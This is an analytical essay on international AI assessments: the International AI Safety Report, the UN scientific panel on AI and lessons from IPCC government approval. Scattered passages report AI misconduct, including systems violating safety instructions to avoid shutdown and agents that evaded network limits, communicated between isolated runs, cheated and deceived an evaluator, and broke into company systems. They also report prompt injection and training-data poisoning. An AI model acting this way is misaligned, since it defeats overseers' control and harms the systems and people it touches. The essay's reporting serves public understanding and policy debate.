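The complaint about tone was partly about what governments had asked for. A report on capabilities and risks will usually be gloomier than one that also weighs the benefits. The interim report's conclusion does list benefits, including better education and medicine, before the dangers. But Seoighe's complaint was also about how the report might be read. The same conclusion includes a warning that no existing technique can provide quantitative guarantees of safety, which a busy minister could easily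 take to mean that nothing works.

Seoighe's notes had some effect outside the report. Pouget and colleagues cited the first one to support their criticism that the report covered only risks, when many countries care at least as much about benefits. If he had made his objection only in a meeting, they might never have known about it.

Seoighe's influence on later editions is harder to judge. The introduction to the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), has a more cheerful passage about how AI helps people and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". That might be a response to Seoighe, but the passage doesn't mention him.

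The series has moved further from what he wanted on human rights. Neither full report has a section on human-rights assessments. The 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias and privacy, which were the closest to his concern, and leaves human rights to other assessments. He got more of what he wanted on social effects, since that edition has sections on manipulation, human autonomy and how societies can become more resilient.

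Neither full report has a "Differing views" section, but the rules also allow dissent in footnotes, so its absence doesn't prove that the panel was unanimous. Both reports acknowledge that their contributors disagree (the 2025 edition says "on several questions, minor and major"), but these acknowledgements don't specify who disagreed or about what.

### Five publications in 21 months

| Publication | Date | Experts credited | Writers, including leads |
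|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 17 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | No total given | 18 |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | No total given | 13 |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 |

Governments and newspapers usually quote the number of experts involved, but most of those experts did not write the report. The interim report's 75 experts comprised 32 panel members, 26 senior advisers and 17 writers. Only four of those 17 writers also helped write the 2026 edition, so Bengio has provided much of the continuity.

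He kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them and civil society to submit evidence for the next one. Nineteen civil-society organisations reviewed the first full report alongside the companies, and 30 reviewed the second. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Royal Society.

By 2026 the review had two stages. Specialists first commented on early drafts of sections in their fields. The writers then combined the sections and sent the whole draft to the panel, the senior advisers and the outside organisations. Bengio and colleagues say they incorporated the feedback "where appropriate", so the writers and the chair again decided which feedback to use.

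All this takes time, even without government approval. Writing of the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication. During those weeks, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note at the front of the report, admitting that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. He warned that AI had gained capabilities since his colleagues wrote their assessments of the risks.

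The note shows the advantage of a chair who controls the text. If delegates from 30 governments had needed to approve it, the report might have come out late or without any mention of o3. But the note didn't update the report's chapters, which still described AI as of early December.

The Key Updates were a more systematic solution. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) focused on models that reason step by step and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, the best score rose from under 5 per cent for models released in early 2024 to about 26 per cent by August 2025.

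A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. It found that developers had become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, but a skilled attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. It also cited research in which as few as 250 malicious documents hidden in a model's training data were enough to make the model misbehave when given a particular prompt.

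The updates were quicker partly because fewer outsiders checked them. The panel gave feedback on both, but neither lists companies or civil-society groups as reviewers. The first update lists five outside experts who commented, and the second lists three.

Even with the updates, the evidence was soon out of date. The second full report, which covers research published before December 2025, stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months after the report came out, the evaluator METR measured a model that could complete tasks six times as long, if "reliably" is taken to mean an 80 per cent success rate.

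### The narrowing to emerging risks

The first full report was meant to be comprehensive, as the rules require. In the interim report, Bengio had promised to say more about the environment and about the "AI divide" between countries that benefit from the technology and countries that don't. Coverage of the environment grew from about a page to about eleven, but the 2026 report dropped that section.

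The second full report covers only emerging risks, those at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first had six sections on systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The second has two, on jobs and human autonomy. It no longer has sections on the environment, privacy, copyright, the AI divide or the concentration of the AI market.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the change, which followed what Bengio calls extensive consultation. They think a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, because governments there find it hardest to decide whether to act or wait for better evidence. They also point out that the Bletchley Declaration singled out the risks of frontier AI. And they did not want to duplicate other assessments, particularly the new United Nations panel's.

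The first reason is good, but it does not fully explain which topics they kept and which they cut. Emerging risks can include harms that are already happening. The report still covers scams and fake sexual images, which already have many victims, and the evidence on some of those harms is fairly solid. It is also not obvious why AI's effect on jobs counts as an emerging risk while the concentration of the industry in a few companies does not. People who put present harms and corporate power first could reasonably feel that their topics were the ones cut.

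The third reason depended on a UN panel report that did not yet exist. The second full International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, five months before the panel released even a preliminary one. A government that wanted a current international assessment of bias or privacy had to use the January 2025 edition.

Pouget and colleagues had considered this choice in 2024. They warned that a narrow report could suggest that frontier risks matter most, and could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on AI. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to quarrel about. They therefore recommended two reports: a broad one from the UN, written with deep involvement from member states, and a separate annual one on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. Bengio's decision in 2026 roughly follows that plan.

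India, the host of the next summit, had interests beyond the report's scope. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. He also listed the concentration of power among the report's subjects, although the report no longer had a section on market concentration.

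### The findings of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI had improved quickly but unevenly. Systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, though probably fewer than one in ten people did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Criminals and hackers linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but they were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. AI had not affected total employment, though demand for early-career workers had weakened in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Early evidence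 suggested that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Safeguards were improving but still failed, so the report favours using several layers of protection and preparing society for the failures that get through. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures were voluntary.

### Who will produce the next one

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, is the latest full report. It lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, one fewer than before, because the United States declined to back the report.

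The project still has no permanent host. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025), the UK promised to maintain the secretariat until a permanent international institution exists. Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts. The international network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work, but its membership was limited. The International Science Council was less politically contentious, but its funding was less secure. In 2026 the secretariat was still at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

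According to Mila, Bengio also co-led the UN panel's preliminary report with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. If he stays in both roles and both series continue, he could be responsible for two reports in 2027.

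## The United Nations panel: forty scientists appointed by the General Assembly

All 193 members of the United Nations have a part in its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, wrote the panel's rules and appointed its 40 members. By comparison, the International AI Safety Report has advisers from 29 countries.

Governments have less reason to trust an assessment they had no part in. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

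The panel also has a wider scope than the International AI Safety Report. It covers benefits, inequality and human rights as well as danger, and in many countries the first three are more pressing. For patients who speak Tigrinya, for example, unreliable AI is a greater danger than highly capable AI. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak the language, and the panel reports that machine translation for Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

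Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that bodies like this depend on a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

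The idea for the panel came from Secretary-General António Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the body spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the global discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a factual, scientific basis. In September 2024, governments agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

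They then spent months negotiating its rules, including who would choose the members. Global Partners Digital (2025), which works on human rights and technology, reported that an early draft included an independent appointment committee, but that a later draft gave states more control. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is usually known as resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

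### Choosing the members

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General publishes criteria and calls for candidates. Governments can nominate people, and he must give their nominations "due consideration", but candidates do not need a government's support. Candidates must disclose any interests that could affect their impartiality. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, chosen for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and levels of technological development. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN.

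The General Assembly appoints the members, but the Secretary-General's list has exactly as many names as there are seats, so he has most of the influence over who serves. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint the people on his list, over the objections of the United States, for a term that ends on 11 February 2029.

The members come from 37 countries. Eight members are from Africa, and China, Germany and the United States have two each. The other 156 states have no national on the panel and take part only through the Assembly and the UN's meetings. The limit applies to nationality, not to where people work, so a member from a poor country may have spent years at a rich country's university.

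The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines. Each year the panel must write one summary report that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive, and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views.

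The resolution has no rule for settling disagreements among members. It does not give the co-chairs the final say that Bengio has over the International AI Safety Report, and it gives members no right to have their objections published.

### The exclusion of military AI

The panel may not assess military AI. This restriction broadened during the negotiations. The UN General Assembly's draft of early June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only when it described the Global Digital Compact. A draft of 24 June applied the limit to the resolution itself. A draft of 17 July extended it to everything the panel does, and that wording remained in the final text.

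The exclusion may have made the panel easier for military powers to accept, but it leaves a large gap. The preliminary report does not cover autonomous weapons, although German participants in Brauner and colleagues' study rated AI determining warfare among the three riskiest scenarios. The panel also leaves out the military aspects of chemical and biological weapons.

The boundary is hard to draw because soldiers and civilians can use the same AI. The panel describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A company could use that discovery to protect its computers, and criminals or armies could use it to attack them. The panel can assess the danger from criminals but not from armies, which may have far more money and skill.

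### How the panel wrote its first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In roughly three months of work, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the writing took "about a month and a half". Bengio's team spent six and a half months on its 2024 interim report, which had a narrower scope.

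The members had full discretion over the content. They describe the result as "a broad consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. They write in their disclaimer that the agreement was not "unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

Ressa described the agreement differently at the launch, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. She said the need for agreement pushed the text towards the centre, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

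The disclaimer doesn't establish that every member accepted every finding, which would have been reassuring. An expert on farming, for example, may have had no strong opinion about whether AI systems deceive their evaluators, and may have trusted the colleagues who did. Some claims in the report could therefore be more or less alarming than a few members would have liked.

### Findings

The panel organised its findings into seven domains. The table gives one example from each.

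| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| AI science | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
| The economy | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect |
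| Security and the environment | By hiding instructions in documents and code, attackers got popular AI coding agents to run harmful commands as often as 84% of the time |
| Human rights and democracy | Additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and children | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes |
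| Governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |

Several of the main findings are about who controls AI. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The panel concludes that a country can have access to AI and still have little influence over how it works. Its government may depend on systems that it can't build, inspect or adapt. Experts who worry most about present harms and concentrated power will find more of their concerns here than in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

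The panel also finds that AI's benefits depend on how people use it. It describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. But on a later test of what they had learned, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints greatly reduced this problem. Optimists and pessimists about AI could therefore quote different results from the same experiment.

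The panel's discussion of danger focuses on AI agents. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the panel says there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It also says the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The panel's report cites a study in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters predicted how AI would affect the American economy. Most of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same scenario for AI progress. They differed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would improve. At the launch, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, gave almost the opposite explanation, that economists typically disagree because they have different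 expectations of where AI is going. The study is better evidence than his remark, although one study can't settle the question.

### What the panel could not establish

The members list areas in which they can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI helps terrorists or criminals to make chemical and biological weapons
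- how much energy, water and other resources AI uses over its whole life
- what effects the global supply chain for AI has, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
- whether laws, standards and company policies on AI work
- how people's individual use of AI changes society over time

Some of these gaps are in areas where the public and experts disagree. In Pew's survey, for example, the public was more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the panel found too little evidence to say which group was right.

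The evidence is also uneven because economists have mostly studied rich countries, large companies and formal jobs. Their results may not apply where most of the world's workers live. This limits what a globally representative panel can achieve, since its task under the resolution is to synthesise existing research. Its eight African experts can't summarise studies of African workers that nobody has done, but they can notice that those studies are missing, which a panel drawn only from rich countries might not.

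### The reaction in New York and Geneva

The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, before the report came out. Bengio said later that governments had asked many questions about the concentration of power and about countries' ability to control their own AI. The Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel expected more than 30 of its members to attend. A speaker at the plenary session recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* mentioned thousands of participants. Under the resolution, the panel presents its findings, participants discuss AI governance, and the dialogue's own co-chairs write a summary. The dialogue did not have to accept or reject the report.

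Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One pointed out that the IPCC had described climate change for decades without getting governments to do enough about it. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". Ressa said the lack of recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

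The panel did not keep the two entirely separate. The preliminary report states that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. Because the UN created the panel, it might have been better to leave that suggestion to others.

The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting the concentration of power more directly than earlier UN documents did, but criticises it for not recommending reforms to redistribute control. The resolution forbids the panel from making such recommendations, so the objection applies to the resolution rather than the panel.

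In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that it leaves out the people who design and train those systems, and that policies based on it could overlook them too. This is a fair criticism of the definition, which other organisations may copy. It is less fair to the rest of the report, which discusses companies at length and attributes much of the harm to their design decisions. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask how the panel secures its independence.

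### The thematic briefs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief.

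The panel used both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR. It concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, but it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says more bluntly that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

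The brief defines loss of control broadly, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Many other writers use the term only when people also have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents could count under the brief's definition but not the narrower one, since people did stop them.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel chose the wrong example and blamed the wrong party. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and failed to enforce the rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather hold companies liable than look for technical fixes. They also object to the brief's language, such as its statement that agents, to benefit the group, "willingly took the risk" of getting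 no reward.

Their complaint about language is reasonable, because a disclaimer near the start of a document doesn't stop readers from imagining a human mind later. But misalignment and corporate negligence are compatible explanations. The panel itself said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. A court could make a company pay for the damage without knowing why its agents cheated, but engineers need to know why to prevent the next incident.

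The panel's later brief on capacity-building is closer to what governments had asked for before the Geneva dialogue. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's main finding that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models. They can use systems built for specific tasks in health or farming, and work with native speakers to test how well AI performs in their languages.

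### The cost of breadth and speed

The panel covered seven domains in three months, which left little room for detail. Its findings fill about thirty pages and give only a few sentences to some subjects, such as biological weapons, that take up whole sections of the International AI Safety Report. In its account of its work, the panel mentions no outside reviewers and leaves wider consultation with experts for later.

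The report also shows signs of haste. The executive summary says automated laboratories increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold, but the main text says they produced ten times as much data, which need not mean ten times as many discoveries. The summary also says over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The main text puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, compares 2018 with 1940, and refers only to the United States.

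These mistakes are small, but they are in the summary, which is the part busy officials are most likely to read. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so someone who reads only Arabic or Chinese could not have checked the summary against the full report.

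The reference list has 386 entries but repeats several works, including the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panel relies on that report for some of its main points, such as the evidence dilemma and the lack of independent safety testing. Bengio led both projects, so governments should not treat a conclusion that appears in both as two independent opinions.

The panel answers that the report was only preliminary. Its members wanted governments to have something to discuss in Geneva, and they promised to update their findings and to examine urgent subjects in briefs. The Geneva meeting is a good reason for a short first report, since a more thorough one would have come too late and its figures would have been older. The brief on the OpenAI incident also shows that the panel can study one subject closely within weeks. But briefs can't fill every gap quickly, because the same 40 people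 have to find time for each one, and the panel has also proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work.

The panel promised in its press release of 1 July to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. That leaves the members about ten months, long enough to have specialists outside the panel check each domain. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its session beginning in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end.

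## Should governments approve or endorse the text?

Governments do not have to agree to the findings of either of the two international assessments of AI. Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel's 40 scientists settle their own text. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each IPCC climate report sentence by sentence.

A government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later as somebody else's opinion. But the power to approve findings also lets governments weaken them or delay them until they are out of date. Whether governments should approve AI assessments depends on which effect is larger, and the IPCC has more than thirty years of experience with both.

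### How line-by-line approval works

An IPCC report can run to more than 2,000 pages. Governments approve a summary of about 30 pages line by line, then accept the report as a whole. De Pryck describes the procedure in *Governmental Approval*, drawing on the published research, participants' accounts and her own observation of IPCC meetings.

Governments decide whether to commission a report, and they approve its outline. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" even at that stage. The authors then write the report themselves, and governments comment on the second draft and on drafts of the summary.

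The approval session usually lasts a week. Staff project the text on a screen and delegates ask for changes, while the authors sit on a podium and judge whether each change fits the full report. If a few delegations are still unhappy with a sentence, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal meeting that often takes place in a corridor. If many are unhappy, they go to a "contact group", co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The delegates have approved a sentence once nobody else asks to speak about it.

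If delegates can't agree on a sentence, they can delete it or record the disagreement in a footnote. They dislike seeing their countries named in the summary, so they usually ask to put their objections in the minutes, which far fewer people read.

The authors have some power too, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. De Pryck retells a story from the philosopher John Broome, who helped write the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report. Governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

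Unanimous approval is also limited evidence of what the world's governments think. *The Politics of Approval* gives attendance figures for the sessions that approved five of the IPCC's synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one session, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not attend two contact groups at once. In the most recent round of reports, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions.

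But approval can correct for an imbalance among the authors. In the last two rounds, 60 per cent of the scientists who drafted the summaries came from 14 countries, and about a third of them came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Developing countries use the approval session to challenge how those scientists have framed the problem. An AI assessment written mostly by people from rich countries could benefit from the same challenge.

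### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, representatives of 107 countries met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to limit climate change, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The economist Robert Stavins had co-led the chapter on international cooperation. His *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) describes what happened to the part of the summary on that topic.

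The delegates reached that part at about ten o'clock on the Friday night and would not discuss the draft in the full session. The chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. It met in private until after one in the morning and deleted almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. More than once, the group removed a sentence or an example because of objections from only one or two countries. The full session approved the remaining text at about three.

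Stavins didn't blame any particular country. Several, and perhaps most, of the delegates in the contact group also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations. They rejected text that might weaken their position there, although the text was about research on those negotiations. Stavins concluded that the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity".

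Governments also removed emissions graphs from the same summary. Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* attributes the removal to developing countries, which feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action. The Center for American Progress compared the summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had cut figures and text that sorted countries by income. The material stayed in the full report, which suggests that governments objected more to its prominence than to its accuracy.

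The three scientists who chaired the working group answered Stavins eleven days after he wrote to them. Their letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), defends the summary as scientifically credible because its authors had agreed to the final text. It adds that the deletions did not affect the chapters or the longer technical summary, where anyone could still read the missing findings.

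This is a good answer to the charge that governments made the summary false, but a weaker one to the charge that they made it uninformative, since the summary is the part that most officials and journalists read. The authors' consent is also hard to interpret, because an author still negotiating at one in the morning might agree to cuts they considered foolish if the likely alternative was no text.

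Berlin was probably an extreme case, because the delegates were judging research on their own work. Four researchers at the Carnegie Institution for Science studied the procedure more broadly and found that it often made summaries slightly longer but clearer. They followed one summary through every draft, and most of the changes linked to governments came before the approval session began. Chris Field, one of the four, called the procedure "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, but he had helped to run it as co-chair of an IPCC working group.

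These findings are compatible with Stavins's complaint, because governments could improve many sentences and still remove the most important one. In 2023, for example, Finland wanted a summary to state that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Researchers also can't easily count what authors never wrote. De Pryck reports that authors check their drafts for statements a government would reject, which can lead them to censor themselves.

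### Does approval make findings harder to ignore?

De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers. People generally expect that a government won't dispute a statement it has approved in later UN talks. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy, where it helps that the government being sued approved the text.

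Approval doesn't oblige a government to do anything, or even to agree. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of a report on global warming of 1.5°C, then had the minutes state that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a proposal to "welcome" the report.

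Governments also use findings they have never approved line by line. At climate talks in Bali in 2007, negotiators discussed a proposal, taken from a chapter of the full IPCC report, for dividing emission cuts between rich and poor countries. They rejected it, but *The Politics of Approval* cites research showing that it shaped their discussions.

Approval therefore seems to help most when a finding is used in a negotiation or a court case. AI has no equivalent yet of the UN climate convention, under which almost every government negotiates using the same scientific reports. Delegates would have less reason to fight over a summary on AI, but their approval would also be less useful.

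Government approval need not cause much delay. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's whole process at five to seven years, and the approval session takes about a week of that. The earlier rounds of government comments take longer, and so can disputes about the schedule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* describes a meeting where governments approved the outlines of the next reports without settling when the reports would appear. An extra week would do little harm to an assessment of AI, but a dispute over the schedule could make its findings on AI capabilities useless.

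### Two blueprints for AI

Researchers have proposed two ways to get some of the benefits of approval with fewer of the drawbacks. One is the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended in their 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford. Governments would be deeply involved in the broad UN report, while independent scientists would be in charge of the one on advanced AI's risks.

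This prevents governments from editing the sentences they would be most tempted to change. But the most alarming findings would then appear in the report that governments had the least part in and could most easily disown.

The other plan would have scientists and governments work on the same text. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a response to an early draft of the UN resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that the General Assembly elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently working for a government or an AI company, would write an annual report.

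The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, much as states attach reservations to treaties. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not.

Morse and colleagues took the two-thirds rule from the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both use it for important decisions. They rejected the IPCC's unanimity rule because getting every government to agree would take too long for an annual report on a fast-moving technology. They wanted governments to be able to intervene on matters of broad concern but otherwise let the experts publish on time.

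Even this could be slow, because the council would meet three times a year and a report that missed one meeting might wait four months for the next. In recent years, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every four months.

Four months after the proposal, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and gave governments no vote on what the experts write. It adopted neither the council nor the two-thirds rule.

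### One sentence under four rules

Suppose a draft includes the sentence, "Existing safeguards would probably not prevent a loss of control of much more capable AI systems." The scientists who wrote it think the evidence supports it. The government of one large country wants it removed because officials there think it will frighten investors.

**A chair decides** the wording of the International AI Safety Report. If a country's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel objects to a sentence, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, looks for wording that everyone can accept, perhaps by changing "would probably not" to "might not". If that fails, he can keep the original and print the nominee's dissent. Bengio and colleagues list 32 nominees for the 2026 edition, from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. He could keep the sentence even if all of them objected, or delete it even if none did.

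**The panel seeks consensus.** The country has no representative on the UN panel, so it needs a member who shares its doubts. Bengio explained the panel's procedure to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). At the end of the writing, each member could review the whole report and have a disagreement stated at the back, but nobody could veto the majority view. No member had a disagreement stated in the preliminary report. A single doubter therefore could not remove the sentence, though ten might get it softened, because members try hard to agree before anyone needs to dissent.

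**Governments approve each line.** If a country's delegate objects to a sentence, the authors defend it and the chair asks both sides to work out new wording in a small group. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapter, but the country can block the original. They might settle on "Researchers disagree about whether existing safeguards would prevent a loss of control", which is true but tells a minister much less. If they can't agree, the delegates may delete the sentence, leaving it only in the full report.

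Under the proposal, a country needs votes from two-thirds of the council's 40 members, or 27, to change a sentence. If 14 members want to keep the sentence, the change fails. Absences also help preserve the text, because the threshold is two-thirds of all members, absent or not. A country with no allies can only add a footnote.

| Rule | What one objecting country can do alone | What it takes to change the sentence |
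|---|---|---|
| A chair decides | Have its nominee's dissent printed | The chair's agreement |
| Panel consensus | Nothing directly | Enough scientists to shift the consensus |
| Line-by-line approval | Block the sentence | Agreement between the authors and every government |
| Two-thirds amendment | Add a footnote | 27 of 40 states |

The last rule protects experts from a lone objector but not from a large bloc. The Group of 77, which negotiates for developing countries, has 134 members, all but one of them among the UN's 193 member states. With the same share of the council's seats, the group would hold about 28, enough to rewrite any sentence if its members voted together, though they often wouldn't. Its actual number of seats could differ, because Morse and colleagues suggested reserving three or four seats for each region and holding open elections for the rest.

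Final approval gives states another chance to weaken the sentence. Fourteen states are too few to change it directly, but they can deny the whole report a two-thirds majority. They could offer to vote for the report if the experts toned the sentence down.

I would expect the sentence to survive best under a chair who believed it, and worst under line-by-line approval.

### The United States withholds its support

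A government backs the International AI Safety Report by nominating someone to comment on drafts, not by approving the text. The United States backed the first full report in 2025 but not the second, which came out in February 2026. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

It was unclear whether US officials disliked the contents or were avoiding international commitments in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The refusal did not stop the report or change its text, whereas under line-by-line approval a single unwilling government could have done both. But other governments now have a report on AI risk that lacks the support of the country where most leading AI companies are based.

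Nine days after the report came out, the United States explained its objections to the UN's work on AI and asked for a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the scientific panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

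The American representative spoke of sovereignty and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the American view, the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." She said the United States would speed up innovation and work with like-minded countries, and would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

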